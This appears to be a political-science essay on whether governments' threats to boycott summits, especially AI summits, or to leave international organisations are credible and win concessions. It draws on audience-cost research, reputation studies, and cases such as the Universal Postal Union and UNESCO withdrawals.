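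A belligerence cost does not commit a leader to a boycott, because the leader incurs it by making the threat and cannot recover it by carrying the threat out. Suppose a guest's leader would lose 1.4 in total by threatening a boycott and then attending, and 0.6 of this comes from the public's dislike of the threat itself. Only the other 0.8 depends on whether the leader attends. This is less than 1, so the guest attends, although an observer who had measured only the total would have expected a boycott.

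Voters may also care about a leader's competence, not only consistency. *Duck of Minerva's Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy (2019)*, a post by a co-author of one such study, reports that audiences care more about a leader's competence than about the leader's concern for the nation's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs. If so, a leader who can make backing down look clever risks less disapproval from voters.

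### Do audience costs matter in real crises?

Snyder and Borghard suspect that a broken threat is more noticeable in a survey than in ordinary news coverage, because respondents read about it a minute before giving an opinion. They therefore searched international crises since 1945 for cases in which a fear of punishment for inconsistency had affected the result, and found hardly any.

One reason is that leaders rarely bind themselves to carry out a threat. Snyder and Borghard cite an older study of twentieth-century crises, by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, which found no threat that created a commitment the threatener did not already have. Leaders preferred to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be. Afterwards they could say that the other side's action was not the kind they had meant, or that they had carried out the threat in some milder way, for example that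 "we boycotted their Olympics".

Snyder and Borghard also found that the public cared more about the policy than about whether a leader kept his word. During the Iran hostage crisis, President Jimmy Carter's threats failed to get 52 American hostages released. His opponents attacked him for weakness, but Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions didn't match his threats. In a December 1980 poll, 52% of Americans thought it more important to preserve the hostages' lives than the country's honour.

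The 1962 border war between India and China seems to fit the theory better, though Snyder and Borghard dispute this. Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his uncompromising letters to Beijing in 1959, the Indian public was furious with China, and some historians think this left him unable to compromise. Snyder and Borghard argue that Indians opposed concessions because they saw China as an aggressor and expected to win, and that Nehru was already a hardliner. As the historian Neville Maxwell put it, the controls were locked "in the positions in which Nehru had set them".

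That reading is persuasive but hard to prove. When the public already supports a leader's threat, a leader who backs down is both breaking their word and pursuing an unpopular policy, so it is hard to tell which one the public is punishing. Snyder and Borghard looked for a case in which a public that had opposed military action still punished its leader for not carrying out the threat, but they did not find a clear one.

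Snyder and Borghard's most important objection for bargaining is that the other side may not recognize an audience cost. A threat's audience cost can persuade a host only if the host knows about it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy worried about punishment at home, but Snyder and Borghard judge that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was "completely tone-deaf" to this.

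Democracies have not clearly enjoyed the advantage that Fearon predicted, either. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) re-examined the data behind the statistical studies that had supported his prediction. The data sets covered military disputes, many of which involve no explicit threat, so they contained few threats of any kind and few successful ones by democracies. Using data on actual coercive threats, they found that democracies succeeded no more often than other states.

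Defenders of the theory have a good reply to some of this. If audience costs are large, a leader who expects to back down will not make the threat, and a target that expects the leader to stand firm will give in early. In either case, no leader is seen being punished for backing down. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco 2018) explains that this selection effect led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. The lack of punishment in the historical record is therefore weak evidence against them. Snyder and Borghard accept the point but think it goes too far, since leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and historians can learn from the record what the people involved were worried about.

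Another reply is that only some democracies produce these costs. Potter and Baum analysed 35 years of military disputes and found that voters learn of a leader's blunders only when there is both a widespread, effective press and a strong opposition. In the summit example, if voters would impose a cost of 2 on a leader who backs down, but have only a 40% chance of hearing about it, the leader expects to lose 0.8 and attends the summit.

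Takei and colleagues studied whether the other side expects a leader to lose approval at home for failing to carry out a threat. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a scenario in which a Country A wanted the United States to leave a military base in a neighbouring country. In some versions Country A threatened to remove the base by force and then did nothing, and in others it made no threat. Country A was described as a democracy to some respondents and as a dictatorship to others. The researchers then asked whether the people of Country A would approve of their leader.

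The empty threat lowered expected approval by 28.6 percentage points, so respondents expected foreigners to punish a bluff. The drop was about the same for a democracy (27 points) and a dictatorship (30 points). The threat also made respondents more likely to expect an attack, by 22 points for a democracy and 24 for a dictatorship. This evidence suggests that China's lack of competitive elections would not by itself make a Chinese boycott threat harder to believe than an American one.

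But the experiment does not rebut the story about Khrushchev, because the researchers asked people directly what a foreign public would think, and Khrushchev was apparently not interested in that question. Respondents may also have believed the threat for some reason other than the audience cost. It seems most likely that people understand audience costs when someone draws their attention to them, and that governments in a real dispute often look at other things.

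### Would anyone punish a dropped boycott?

Nearly all of this research concerns threats of war. No experiment seems to have tested what voters think of a leader who vows to boycott a summit and then attends. Bearce and Cook (2015) note that scholars have applied the idea of audience costs to many other subjects, including environmental agreements, but that experiments on how citizens react have given mixed results.

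The nearest parallel to a broken boycott threat may be a broken promise to stay out of a war. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, reasoned that if the public values consistency, it should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. They found evidence that it does. A leader who vows to boycott a summit and then attends makes the same kind of reversal. But the respondents were thinking about a decision that would put American soldiers in danger, which attending a summit does not.

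Researchers could easily build a better test by adapting the survey experiment on tariffs in *Trade Rage* (Casler and Clark 2021). Its versions included one in which the president left things as they were and one in which the president threatened another country and then backed down. It also varied the country and the president's party. Replacing the tariff with a summit boycott, and adding a version in which the president stays away without having made a threat, would show how much of any penalty came from the broken threat.

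No one has yet tested how much voters would punish a leader who threatens to boycott an AI summit and then attends, but there are reasons to expect the penalty to be small. Few voters follow the agenda of an AI summit, so few would notice that their leader had failed to change it. In survey work described by Snyder and Borghard, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs shrink dramatically when a president can point to new information that made backing down sensible. A leader who decides to attend after all can nearly always cite a change in the summit programme. A leader can also boycott partially, by sending a deputy minister, so that the country still takes part while the leader claims to have carried out the threat.

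However, a small penalty for backing down may be enough to make a boycott threat believable. Audience costs have to be large to make a threat of war credible because war does so much harm to the country that wages it. The guest in the summit example would lose only 1 by staying away, and many real governments would lose very little by missing a two-day meeting. Trager and Vavreck asked for a comparison between what a government loses by backing down and what it loses by going ahead, and this comparison is more favourable to boycott threats than to military ones.

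The penalty for backing down is likely to be largest where the public already cared about the demand. Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs arose mainly where the public was hawkish before the threat and had pressed the leader to make it. A Chinese threat to boycott a meeting over Taiwan's place at it would meet these conditions, but a threat over the wording of a paragraph on model evaluation would not meet them in any country. Where the public cares this much, however, attending on the host's terms would be unpopular even if the leader had made no threat, so the threat may be credible without the added penalty for backing down.

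When a leader drops a threatened boycott, the people who notice are mostly professionals, including the host's diplomats, the other delegations, officials in the leader's own ministries, and perhaps a few companies and campaign groups. They cannot vote the leader out, but they can remember what happened and doubt the next threat.

### What others learn from the record

Suppose a host thinks a guest is either firm or soft. A firm guest carries out 90% of its boycott threats when a host refuses its demands, and a soft one carries out 20%. If the host thinks there is a 60% chance that this guest is firm, it expects a 62% chance of a boycott if it refuses. With the numbers used earlier, a host would meet the full demand once that chance reached 57%, so this host would meet it.

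Suppose the guest makes its threat to a different host, which refuses, and the guest attends anyway. Observers should then lower their estimate of the chance that the guest is firm from 60% to about 16%, and of the chance that it will carry out its next threat to 31%. If the guest had stayed away, the second estimate would have risen to 81%. A government that fails to carry out one threat can therefore lose its leverage over every later host to which these numbers still apply. Avoiding that loss may be a better reason to carry out a boycott than anything voters would do.

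The calculation assumes that firmness is a lasting trait, and scholars dispute this. Jonathan Mercer argued in 1996 that observers often attribute a state's behaviour to its situation, and that informative reputations then do not form. For example, a government that threatened a boycott but attended may have done so only because it had a trade deal to sign that week. Others hold that a target needs to consider only the threatening state's power and present interests. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) review this debate in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* and disagree with Mercer. They do not think coercive disputes are too unusual for states to learn from past ones, and in their experiment, described below, a single past episode changed what people expected.

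Cebul and colleagues also discuss whether a reputation belongs to a country or to its leader. According to work they cite by Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth, reputations attach more to leaders with outsized influence over the policy in question, but can also outlast an administration. Cebul and colleagues give President Trump's reputation for unpredictability as an example of one that attaches to a leader. The American reputation for refusing to negotiate with non-state groups that take US citizens hostage belongs to the country.

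A new leader therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't erase it. If the host in the example thinks there is an even chance that the guest's new leader will make a fresh start, it should put the probability of a boycott at about 47%, halfway between 31% and 62%. That is still too low for the host to meet the full demand, but it might meet a smaller one. Cebul and colleagues note that reputations also fade with time, though sometimes unevenly, lasting until a shock makes other states reconsider them.

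It is less clear how much a government's reputation on one subject affects whether others believe its threats on another. A government that abandoned a boycott of a fisheries meeting might still carry one out over AI, because it cares more about AI. Its record is most informative when the stakes, the officials in charge and the consequences of staying away were similar. An AI summit host will therefore probably learn more from what a government did at the previous AI summit than from what it did at a climate conference, and least from its military threats.

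What others learn from a past boycott also depends on whether the government had demanded anything. If it stayed away after a demand was refused, they learn that it carries out its threats. If it made no demand, they learn that it thinks it loses little by being absent. Its later threats to stay away are then easier to believe, but a host also has reason to doubt that a concession would bring it back.

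### Believing that a concession will end the boycott

A host that concedes and is boycotted anyway has changed its agenda for nothing. Suppose this result is worth 1 to the host, compared with 2 if it refuses and the guest stays away. Suppose also that the host is certain of a boycott if it refuses, and let q be the probability that the guest attends if it concedes. Conceding is worthwhile when

5q + 1(1 − q) ≥ 2,

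which means that q must be at least 1/4. If the host puts the chance of attendance at only 20%, it refuses, although it has no doubt at all about the threat.

The host needs more assurance when it is less sure that the guest will carry out its threat, because the guest might still come to the summit on the host's terms if the host refuses. That outcome would be worth 9 to the host.

| Chance of a boycott if the host refuses | Chance of attendance it needs before it concedes |
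|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 42.5% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 70% | 77.5% |
| 60% | 95% |

Below about 57%, the host refuses even if the guest's attendance after a concession is certain, which is the threshold from the earlier calculation.

Schelling wrote in 1966 that "One more step and I shoot" can stop someone only if it carries the assurance that the speaker will not shoot if they stop. Cebul and colleagues argue that later researchers paid too little attention to such assurances because they took the Cold War as their model. A state that deters an attack shows its restraint every day it does nothing, but a state that demands a change has no such record, because the other side must comply before it can find out whether more demands are coming.

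One argument is that power has opposite effects on the two parts of coercion, threats and assurances. A powerful state can carry out a threat more easily, so its threats are more credible. But it can also make new demands later, so its assurances are less credible. Greater power can therefore help or hurt coercion, depending on which effect is larger.

The table shows how gaining power could make a guest's threat less effective. Suppose a host sees a 70% chance that the guest will boycott if the host refuses a concession, and an 80% chance that the guest will attend if the host grants it. Conceding is worthwhile only if the chance of attendance is at least 77.5%, so the host concedes. If the guest grows more powerful and the two figures become 90% and 40%, the minimum falls to 42.5%, and the host refuses even though it finds the threat much more believable.

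Cebul and colleagues think this helps to explain why the United States so often fails to coerce weaker states. They cite Robert Art and Patrick Cronin, who studied 15 prominent American attempts and found no complete success. Cebul and colleagues also discuss Iraq, whose foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that it had no guarantee against attack whether or not it complied with the UN weapons inspections that followed the 1991 Gulf War. By 2002–3, Saddam Hussein had little reason to meet American demands if he expected Washington to remove him anyway. By contrast, Libya's Muammar al-Gadhafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 after seeking and receiving assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. The United States intervened militarily against him in 2011, which probably made later American assurances of this kind harder to believe.

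Because cases like these have many possible explanations, the researchers also ran an experiment. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to act as advisers in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened to confront American forces in the region if the United States refused. Some respondents read that China had the stronger forces in the area, and others read that the United States did. Respondents also read about an earlier agreement between China and Vietnam over other islands. Some read that China had kept it, and the rest read that China had since pressed Vietnam for more.

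Respondents rated how likely China was to confront American forces if the United States refused its demand, and how likely if the United States gave in. The first rating measured the credibility of China's threat, and the second measured the credibility of its assurance that it would not confront them if the United States gave in. On these five-point scales, Chinese superiority made the threat about 0.4 points more credible and the assurance about 0.2 points less credible. If China had kept the agreement with Vietnam, respondents found the assurance about 0.35 points more credible and were about 13% less willing to resist the demand, but there was no detectable effect on the threat's credibility.

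As the researchers had predicted, greater power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable, but the effect on the threat was about twice as large. On balance, a stronger China was more likely to get its way. Cebul and colleagues point out that the typical respondent had thought China only as likely as not to follow through, so more power could still make the threat more convincing. Where everyone already believes the threat, more power might only damage the assurance. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The effects were also modest, and the respondents were members of the public imagining a military crisis.

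The argument probably applies to boycott threats in a somewhat different form. A host that gives in over the agenda risks a second demand, about the guest list or the closing text, rather than a military attack. It would still need the guest as much as before, and would have shown that it gives in. Cebul and colleagues suggest that assurances matter most when likely future disputes resemble the present one, and a series of summits produces similar disputes every year. Todd Sechser, whose work they build on, argues that weak targets resist strong challengers to look tough and deter later demands. Cebul and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that the target expects those demands whatever it does, and so gains nothing by giving in. Either explanation gives a host a reason to refuse the demands of a guest it badly wants to attend.

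The way a government makes its threat can also weaken its assurance that it will attend if its demands are met. Cebul and colleagues describe Max Abrahms's argument that terrorists face a "credibility paradox", because the violence that makes their threats believable also makes people doubt that they would stop if they got what they asked for. A government that denounces a summit as a sham designed to hold back its companies faces a milder version of this problem. Its threat to stay away sounds sincere, but the host will wonder why it would attend just because one session had changed.

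A guest can reassure the host that it will attend after a concession by building a record of keeping to settlements and not asking for more. Cebul and colleagues call this a reputation for restraint and distinguish it from a reputation for honesty, so a government caught bluffing may still be one that keeps its agreements. The guest can also publicly promise to attend if it gets the concession. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus have modelled assurances on the assumption that leaders are punished at home for breaking them. Suppose a boycott is worth 7 to the guest and attending after a concession is worth 6. If breaking its promise would reduce the value of the boycott by at least 1, the host can believe the promise.

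The host can also fix the problem by making its concession depend on attendance. It might circulate a revised agenda that takes effect only when the guest's minister has registered, or leave the disputed sentence in brackets until the delegation is in the room. If the guest then stays away, the host returns to its original plan and gets 2 instead of 1. If a boycott is otherwise certain, the host loses nothing by making this offer, however little it trusts the guest.

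## How often do states carry out threats to leave, and how often do they win concessions?

No one seems to have counted boycott threats. The closest substitute is the record of states leaving international organisations, which the political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas spent more than a decade compiling. Leaving an organisation is a bigger step than missing a meeting, but both threats have the same form: a state says it will not take part unless the others change something.

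### What the record contains

International organisations do not report membership changes to a common register, but newspapers usually report when a country leaves. *Exit from International Organizations* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) therefore identifies withdrawals from news databases, supplemented by archives and other secondary sources. It covers only formal organisations, defined as those with at least three member states, a founding treaty and their own secretariat.

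A summary in Good Authority's *Good to know* reports 488 exits across 534 organisations between 1914 and 2022. In 101 of these, the other members suspended a state, often after a coup or a rigged election. The other 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide. Although 127 countries have withdrawn from at least one organisation, only 90 of the organisations have lost a member this way. Withdrawals did not become more common in the last 10 to 15 years of the record.

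Threats are much more common than departures. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report that "by some calculations" about 90% of states' threats to withdraw go unfulfilled. Vabulas gave the figure as 80% in an interview with Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book “Exit from International Organizations”*. The lower figure implies that states carry out one threat in five, twice the rate implied by the higher one.

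Threats are harder to count than exits, so some uncertainty is to be expected. A withdrawal leaves a dated letter in a secretariat's files, but a threat may be a single sentence in a campaign speech. Researchers have to decide whether a president who makes the same threat five times has made one threat or five, and whether a formal notice that has not yet taken effect is still only a threat. Vabulas counts such notices as threats. She included the September 2025 announcement by Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger that they would leave the International Criminal Court, because the one-year waiting period had not passed.

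States probably follow through on formal notices of withdrawal far more often than on threats in general. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, write that states announced a withdrawal more than 400 times between 1913 and 2022. If that count is comparable with the 387 withdrawals, most states that formally announced their departure did leave. The 90% figure would mainly describe threats made without formal notice, and other members would be wrong to apply it to a government that has already given notice.

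A study of regional organisations, *Between Crisis and Revival* (Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi, 2025), also suggests a higher rate. It counts more than 120 threats to leave since 1945 and more than 50 exits. If every exit followed one of the counted threats, states carried out roughly 40% of them. If the 120 include only threats that were not carried out, the share is at most about 30%, and lower if some states left without threatening first. It could still easily be above 10%. The rate may be higher because researchers who study a few dozen regional bodies closely record only the more serious threats.

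### Why threats to leave come late

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people unhappy with a firm, an organisation or a state can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Most diplomacy inside an international organisation is voice. Members argue, vote, make backroom deals and ask for temporary exemptions. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that exit often comes after these methods have failed.

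Even a government that has run out of arguments may delay leaving an institution. It has already put money and years of negotiation into its membership. The rules for leaving may be vague or burdensome, officials are used to the way things are, and some of them feel loyal to the institution. Japan, for example, spent decades lobbying the International Whaling Commission to lift the moratorium on commercial whaling agreed in 1982, and announced its withdrawal only in 2018.

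By the time a government threatens to leave, the other members have usually heard its demand many times and refused it. Members tend to settle easy demands through discussion, so a disproportionate share of threats to leave concern demands that are hard to grant. The threat gives the others a new reason to reconsider, which is what they will lose if the member leaves, but it does not make the demand itself more acceptable to them.

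Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that governments are more likely to withdraw when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, which they measure mainly by votes at the UN. Such governments have more to complain about and fewer allies to help them win a vote. States whose power is declining are also more likely to withdraw, since their bargaining position will be worse in a few years, while rising states have reason to wait.

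Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that populism and nationalism do not explain withdrawals in general. Countries with populist leaders do not leave international organisations at a higher rate than others, though those leaders may complain about them more. The two researchers also find no link between leaving and a country's growing dependence on the world economy. Studies disagree about whether organisations with more authority over their members lose more of them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that they do not, but cite a 2021 study by Benjamin Daßler and Tim Heinkelmann-Wild that finds they do.

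These are averages over a century, and individual withdrawals can have ordinary causes. After an austerity budget in the early 2010s, Canada left the UN's tourism organisation, the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Exhibitions Bureau to save money. A government that leaves for this reason is not seeking concessions, and the remaining members could hardly have persuaded it to stay by changing a policy.

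### What leaving costs, and who can be spared

A state that leaves an international organisation suffers outside it as well as inside. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) finds that withdrawal is associated with worse political risk ratings and lower investor confidence. Other states also become less likely to sign treaties with the departing state or elect it to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. Some of this may have other causes, since a political crisis could both lead a country to withdraw and worry its investors.

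The material losses are smaller. In economic organisations, which are more than half of the total, the average state that left lost little. One reason is that the members who would lose most tend to stay. A typical member could therefore lose more by leaving than past leavers did.

Many states that leave international organisations later return. In the 2024 article, the share is 40% across all withdrawals and 49% (53 of 108) for economically powerful states. In later summaries, the two researchers put it at about half. Some states came back to a reformed organisation, but others returned because they themselves had changed. South Africa, for example, left the UN's food and agriculture agency in the 1960s, under pressure over apartheid, and rejoined in 1993 as apartheid was ending.

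Organisations usually survive when a member leaves. When the Seychelles withdrew from the Southern African Development Community in 2003, it complained about its contribution of $550,000 a year. The community continued to grow, and the Seychelles rejoined once its finances had improved. Even among the 51 organisations that lost an economically powerful member, only five later ceased to exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that organisations are more likely to survive after such a loss. But their estimate is so extreme that it probably reflects how few organisations ceased to exist in the following year more than any benefit from the departure.

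An organisation can survive a member's withdrawal but lose much of its usefulness. When the United States left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 1996, the organisation lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and restructured, and Britain and Germany decided to stay because of these reforms. The United States had complained that the organisation was ineffective, but it did not return even after the reforms. Britain withdrew in 2012, and eight other countries followed over the next five years.

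### How often do threats win anything?

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count two-thirds of withdrawals as attempts to negotiate change, but they do not give a matching figure for how many succeeded. They examined the question in a 2023 article in *Global Perspectives*, and in a later policy brief they describe the conditions under which a threat brings reform as "quite nuanced". Their other summaries are fairly discouraging for a government that wants major changes. They report in Good Authority that exits sometimes prompt changes but that exit alone rarely brings deep ones, and they note in the 2024 article that important states do not always get what they want by leaving.

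The regional study by Panke and colleagues finds that threats and exits often lead to institutional change, and that the change often makes the organisation stronger. The government that made the threat may not welcome this, since it may have wanted a weaker organisation. The evidence comes from exploratory case studies, which are better at showing that organisations can emerge stronger than at showing how often they do. In these cases, the direction of reform depended partly on how power and preferences were distributed among the members, and on opportunities that arose outside the organisation.

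Even in a single case, it can be hard to say what a threat achieved. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give the example of President Trump's 2018 threat to leave NATO, after which the allies moved faster towards spending 2% of their national income on defence. The allies had already agreed to that target in 2014, so the threat may have hurried them, but it was not why they accepted the target.

### The Universal Postal Union, 2018–2019

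The Universal Postal Union, a UN agency with 192 member countries, sets the fees that one country's postal service pays another to deliver its small packets and bulky letters. The Trump administration objected that these fees, called terminal dues, were so low for China that sending a small packet from there to the United States cost less than sending one within the United States. This gave Chinese online sellers an advantage over American ones.

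The United States first tried to change the Universal Postal Union's rules from within. In August 2018 Trump signed a memorandum setting out what American negotiators should seek. The union held a special congress in September, but its members could not agree on a reform and postponed the decision until their next regular congress, due in 2020, according to CEP-Research, a postal industry news service.

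On 17 October 2018 the White House announced that the United States would give notice of withdrawal from the union. It also wanted to set its own rates, which the union calls "self-declared rates", as soon as practical and no later than 1 January 2020. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo's letter giving notice reached the union the same day, according to the *Statement of UPU Deputy Director General Pascal Clivaz* (2018). The withdrawal would take effect one year after the letter arrived.

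The notice period set the deadline, so the United States did not have to choose or justify one. The United States also assured the members that it would stay if they found a solution on rates. Its demand was specific enough for the members to know when they had met it.

The union's governing council quickly drew up a plan to speed up the talks. By April 2019 it had three proposals, and in June a postal vote to call another special congress reached the required two-thirds of members, or 128 countries. The congress opened in Geneva on 24 September, a little over three weeks before the American withdrawal was due to take effect.

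On the first day, members rejected Option B, the US-backed proposal for self-declared rates, by 78 votes to 57 in a secret ballot, with nine abstentions (CEP-Research, *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues*, 2019). The result would have been reversed if eleven countries had changed sides. Talks continued late into the night. The discussion was "as much about stamina as acumen", one participant later wrote in the union's magazine, Union Postale (2019).

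The next day the members adopted a compromise, Option V, by acclamation. Countries that receive more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year could begin setting their own rates on 1 July 2020, if they met certain other requirements. A second group could follow in January 2021 (Supply Chain Dive, 2019). The scheme capped annual rate increases to protect buyers and sellers from sudden price jumps (UPU, *Factsheet*, 2019), and its thresholds shielded developing countries with little mail. On 10 October, a week before the withdrawal would have taken effect, the United States revoked its notice.

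Both sides made concessions. The members who had voted down self-declared rates accepted them a day later. The United States accepted a start date six months later than it had demanded, as part of a scheme that phased in the change over several years. Post & Parcel's *U.S. to remain in the Universal Postal Union* reported that Trump's envoy, Peter Navarro, declared that his team had "achieved the President's goal". He was right on the main point, since the United States did get self-declared rates.

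The threat was unusually strong because leaving would have let the United States set its own rates, which was what it was demanding. Refusing would not have protected the other members' exporters from higher American charges, and the union would have lost a founding member. By agreeing, the other members kept the United States in and could write some limits into the new system. In the terms of the summit example, refusal left the others worse off than concession, and the United States preferred leaving to staying on the old terms.

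But the threat may have achieved less than Navarro implied. According to the union's account, several members had raised concerns about covering their costs, and 57 countries voted for the American proposal. A decision was already scheduled for 2020, so some reform might have come without the threat. The safest conclusion is that the threat brought the decision forward by about a year and probably made the result more favourable to the United States.

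The Heritage Foundation's *A U.S. Victory at the Universal Postal Union* concludes that American pressure works when Washington ties it to specific policy changes, and not when it cuts funding without saying what it wants. One success cannot establish this, but the American record elsewhere is consistent with it.

### UNESCO and the 66 bodies

The United States has left UNESCO twice and is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026. In the early 1980s it wanted tighter budgets and more influence, including a rule that decisions needed the support of the countries that provided most of the funding. The other members refused, and the Reagan administration gave notice in 1983. A senior State Department official said the threat of withdrawal would speed up reform.

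The United States' exit from UNESCO did not speed up reform very much. Serious reform came only in 1999, under a new director-general, and the United States returned in 2003. President George W. Bush said that UNESCO "has been reformed", but his administration was also looking for international support for the war in Iraq. After sixteen years it is hard to credit the exit with the reform, and harder still to credit the threat, which had already failed when the United States left.

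The first Trump administration left UNESCO again at the end of 2018, citing bias against Israel among other complaints. When President Biden brought the United States back in 2023, his administration pointed to UNESCO's better management and finances, but it also wanted to stop China from gaining influence while the United States was out. The second Trump administration announced a third departure two years later.

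A government that leaves whenever one party holds power and returns when the other does gives UNESCO little reason to concede. UNESCO can wait for the next election, and it has reason to doubt that a concession to one administration would keep the next one from leaving. The American threat to leave is therefore believable, but the assurance that the United States would stay in return for concessions is weak.

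On 7 January 2026, Trump made a broader announcement, issuing a memorandum that listed 66 international bodies the United States would leave, about half of them connected to the UN. Only six of the 66 are formal organisations by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's definition, and the United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. The six include the International Lead and Zinc Study Group and the body that runs the Colombo Plan, a development scheme in Asia. The United States could not literally withdraw from some of the others, such as the UN University, because they have no member states.

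Six would still be a lot, because the United States had previously withdrawn from only 18 formal organisations in its history, and never from more than two in a year. But the list is poor evidence about threats, because the administration seems to have asked for nothing in return for staying. Good Authority suggests that Trump wanted to show voters that he was acting against "woke" policies and waste. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) points out that the practical effect is also hard to measure, because the administration had already been withdrawing from the work of some of these bodies. The United States stayed in the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank, where it has far more influence and would lose far more by leaving.

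### Why the 90% figure does not show that threats are bluffs

A government that drops a threat may have been bluffing, but it may also have got what it wanted. The United States did not carry out its threat to leave the postal union. In 1959, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands threatened to leave the International Whaling Commission because they were unhappy with its quotas. The commission adjusted its policy, and Britain and Japan stayed. The Netherlands left, but came back in 1962 after further reforms.

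Other threats lapse because of events at home, such as a change of government. In 2020 Trump threatened to reconsider American membership of the World Health Organization unless it made major reforms, and less than two weeks later he announced that he was ending the relationship. The withdrawal would have taken effect in July 2021, but Biden took office that January and cancelled the formal notice. Several African governments have threatened to leave the International Criminal Court and then stayed, although Burundi left in 2017. Vabulas attributes most of these reversals to domestic legal obstacles, changes of government or renewed talks with the court.

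A host deciding whether to believe a threat needs to know instead how often governments carry out their threats after the others refuse their demands. The table shows two imaginary sets of 100 threats, and in each set states do not carry out 90.

| What happened | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| The others conceded and the state stayed | 10 | 65 |
| A change at home ended the threat | 20 | 20 |
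| The others refused and the state left | 10 | 10 |
| The others refused and the state backed down | 60 | 5 |
| Share carried out after a refusal | 10 of 70, or 14% | 10 of 15, or 67% |

Most of the governments in the first set were bluffing, while hardly any in the second were. The host in the summit example should meet the full demand once the chance of a boycott reaches 57%, so it would refuse in the first case and concede in the second. The host cannot tell which set is closer to the truth without knowing how many of the unexecuted threats had won any concession.

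Even a complete list of threats and their results would make threats look more effective than they would be for an ordinary member, because the states that make them tend to have some leverage. Making a threat has drawbacks, so a state that expects the others to ignore it will often say nothing. The Seychelles, for example, would have gained little by issuing an ultimatum to its neighbours.

Other selection effects work in the opposite direction. If everyone knows that a powerful member could leave and do well outside, the others may give it what it wants before it has to ask. The record then shows no threat, even though the possibility of exit produced the concession. A successful threat that a minister makes privately may also never reach the newspapers. And since states usually threaten to leave after persuasion has failed, the threats researchers can see are weighted towards demands that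 the other members most dislike.

The rate at which states carry out their threats is also distorted in both directions, for the same reasons that audience costs are hard to observe. Governments avoid making threats they do not mean, which raises the rate, but other governments concede to threats they believe, which lowers it. It is hard to say which effect is larger. Researchers could make some progress by recording exactly what the government demanded in each threat and whether other governments refused, and by searching archives for threats made in private.

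### From leaving a body to boycotting a negotiation

Almost none of this evidence comes from boycotts. The exit record leaves out informal groups such as the G7, treaties with no secretariat, and milder protests such as skipping a meeting or sending a junior official. It therefore excludes the American boycott of the 2025 G20 summit, and would exclude a government that stayed away from every AI summit. The record also ends in 2022, and it covers a shrinking part of diplomacy because, as Vabulas notes, governments increasingly prefer informal groups to formal organisations.

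The 90% figure should therefore not be used to predict boycotts. A government loses much less by missing a meeting than by leaving an organisation, so a typical boycott threat is probably more credible than a threat to leave, in that the government is more likely to carry it out if its demand is refused. But a single absence also does less harm to the other participants, so they have less reason to concede and the threat is likely to be less effective.

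Exit threats and summit boycotts also differ in timing. Most organisations require six months to a year between a notice of withdrawal and the departure, and the postal union used almost all of that time to find a compromise. A summit host that receives a threat three weeks before the opening has much less time, but it may be able to change the programme in an afternoon, without needing two-thirds of 192 countries to agree to a meeting. A boycott threat can also come early in a dispute, before the government has tried persuasion, so its demand may be easier to grant than those behind most exit threats.

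The reputational damage that follows withdrawal probably carries over least to boycotts. Investors and other governments react to withdrawal partly because the state is abandoning a commitment it made. A government that declines a summit invitation has usually made no such commitment. A closer parallel would be a government that agreed to a series of talks and then refused to attend the next round.

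The benefit to other members when a difficult one is absent may apply fairly well to AI negotiations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the members of the World Health Organization might not have been able to agree on their pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part. This is a guess, but the mechanism is plausible, and it would be stronger in a negotiation that is mainly about writing a text.

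The postal case is the best guide to what a strong boycott threat would look like. The United States made a narrow demand and could have obtained most of it alone. A government that wants fewer restrictions on its own AI companies may be in a similar position, since it can choose not to regulate them whether or not it attends the negotiations. But it cannot get other countries to restrain their companies by staying away.

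Of the AI forums, the World AI Cooperation Organization is the one to which the findings on exit apply most directly, since it has a founding agreement and a planned headquarters. If a member threatens to leave, the others will have to judge whether it is bargaining, whether it has a better alternative, and whether they could manage without it. The summits have no membership to resign from, so past conferences that governments refused to attend are better evidence for them.

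## What happens when the dispute is over who may attend?

Some boycott threats are about who else is invited or left out, and others are about the terms on which the threatener itself may attend. The Soviet Union stopped attending the UN Security Council in January 1950 because it thought the wrong Chinese government held China's seat. In January 2014 the Syrian opposition said it would skip peace talks if Iran came. Mexico's president stayed away from a 2022 summit in Los Angeles because the United States would not invite three other governments. Taiwan has repeatedly argued with China over how it may attend summits that China hosts. Similar disputes arose when Britain invited China to the Bletchley Park AI summit and when the United States excluded South Africa from the 2026 G20.

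### Why a seat is hard to bargain over

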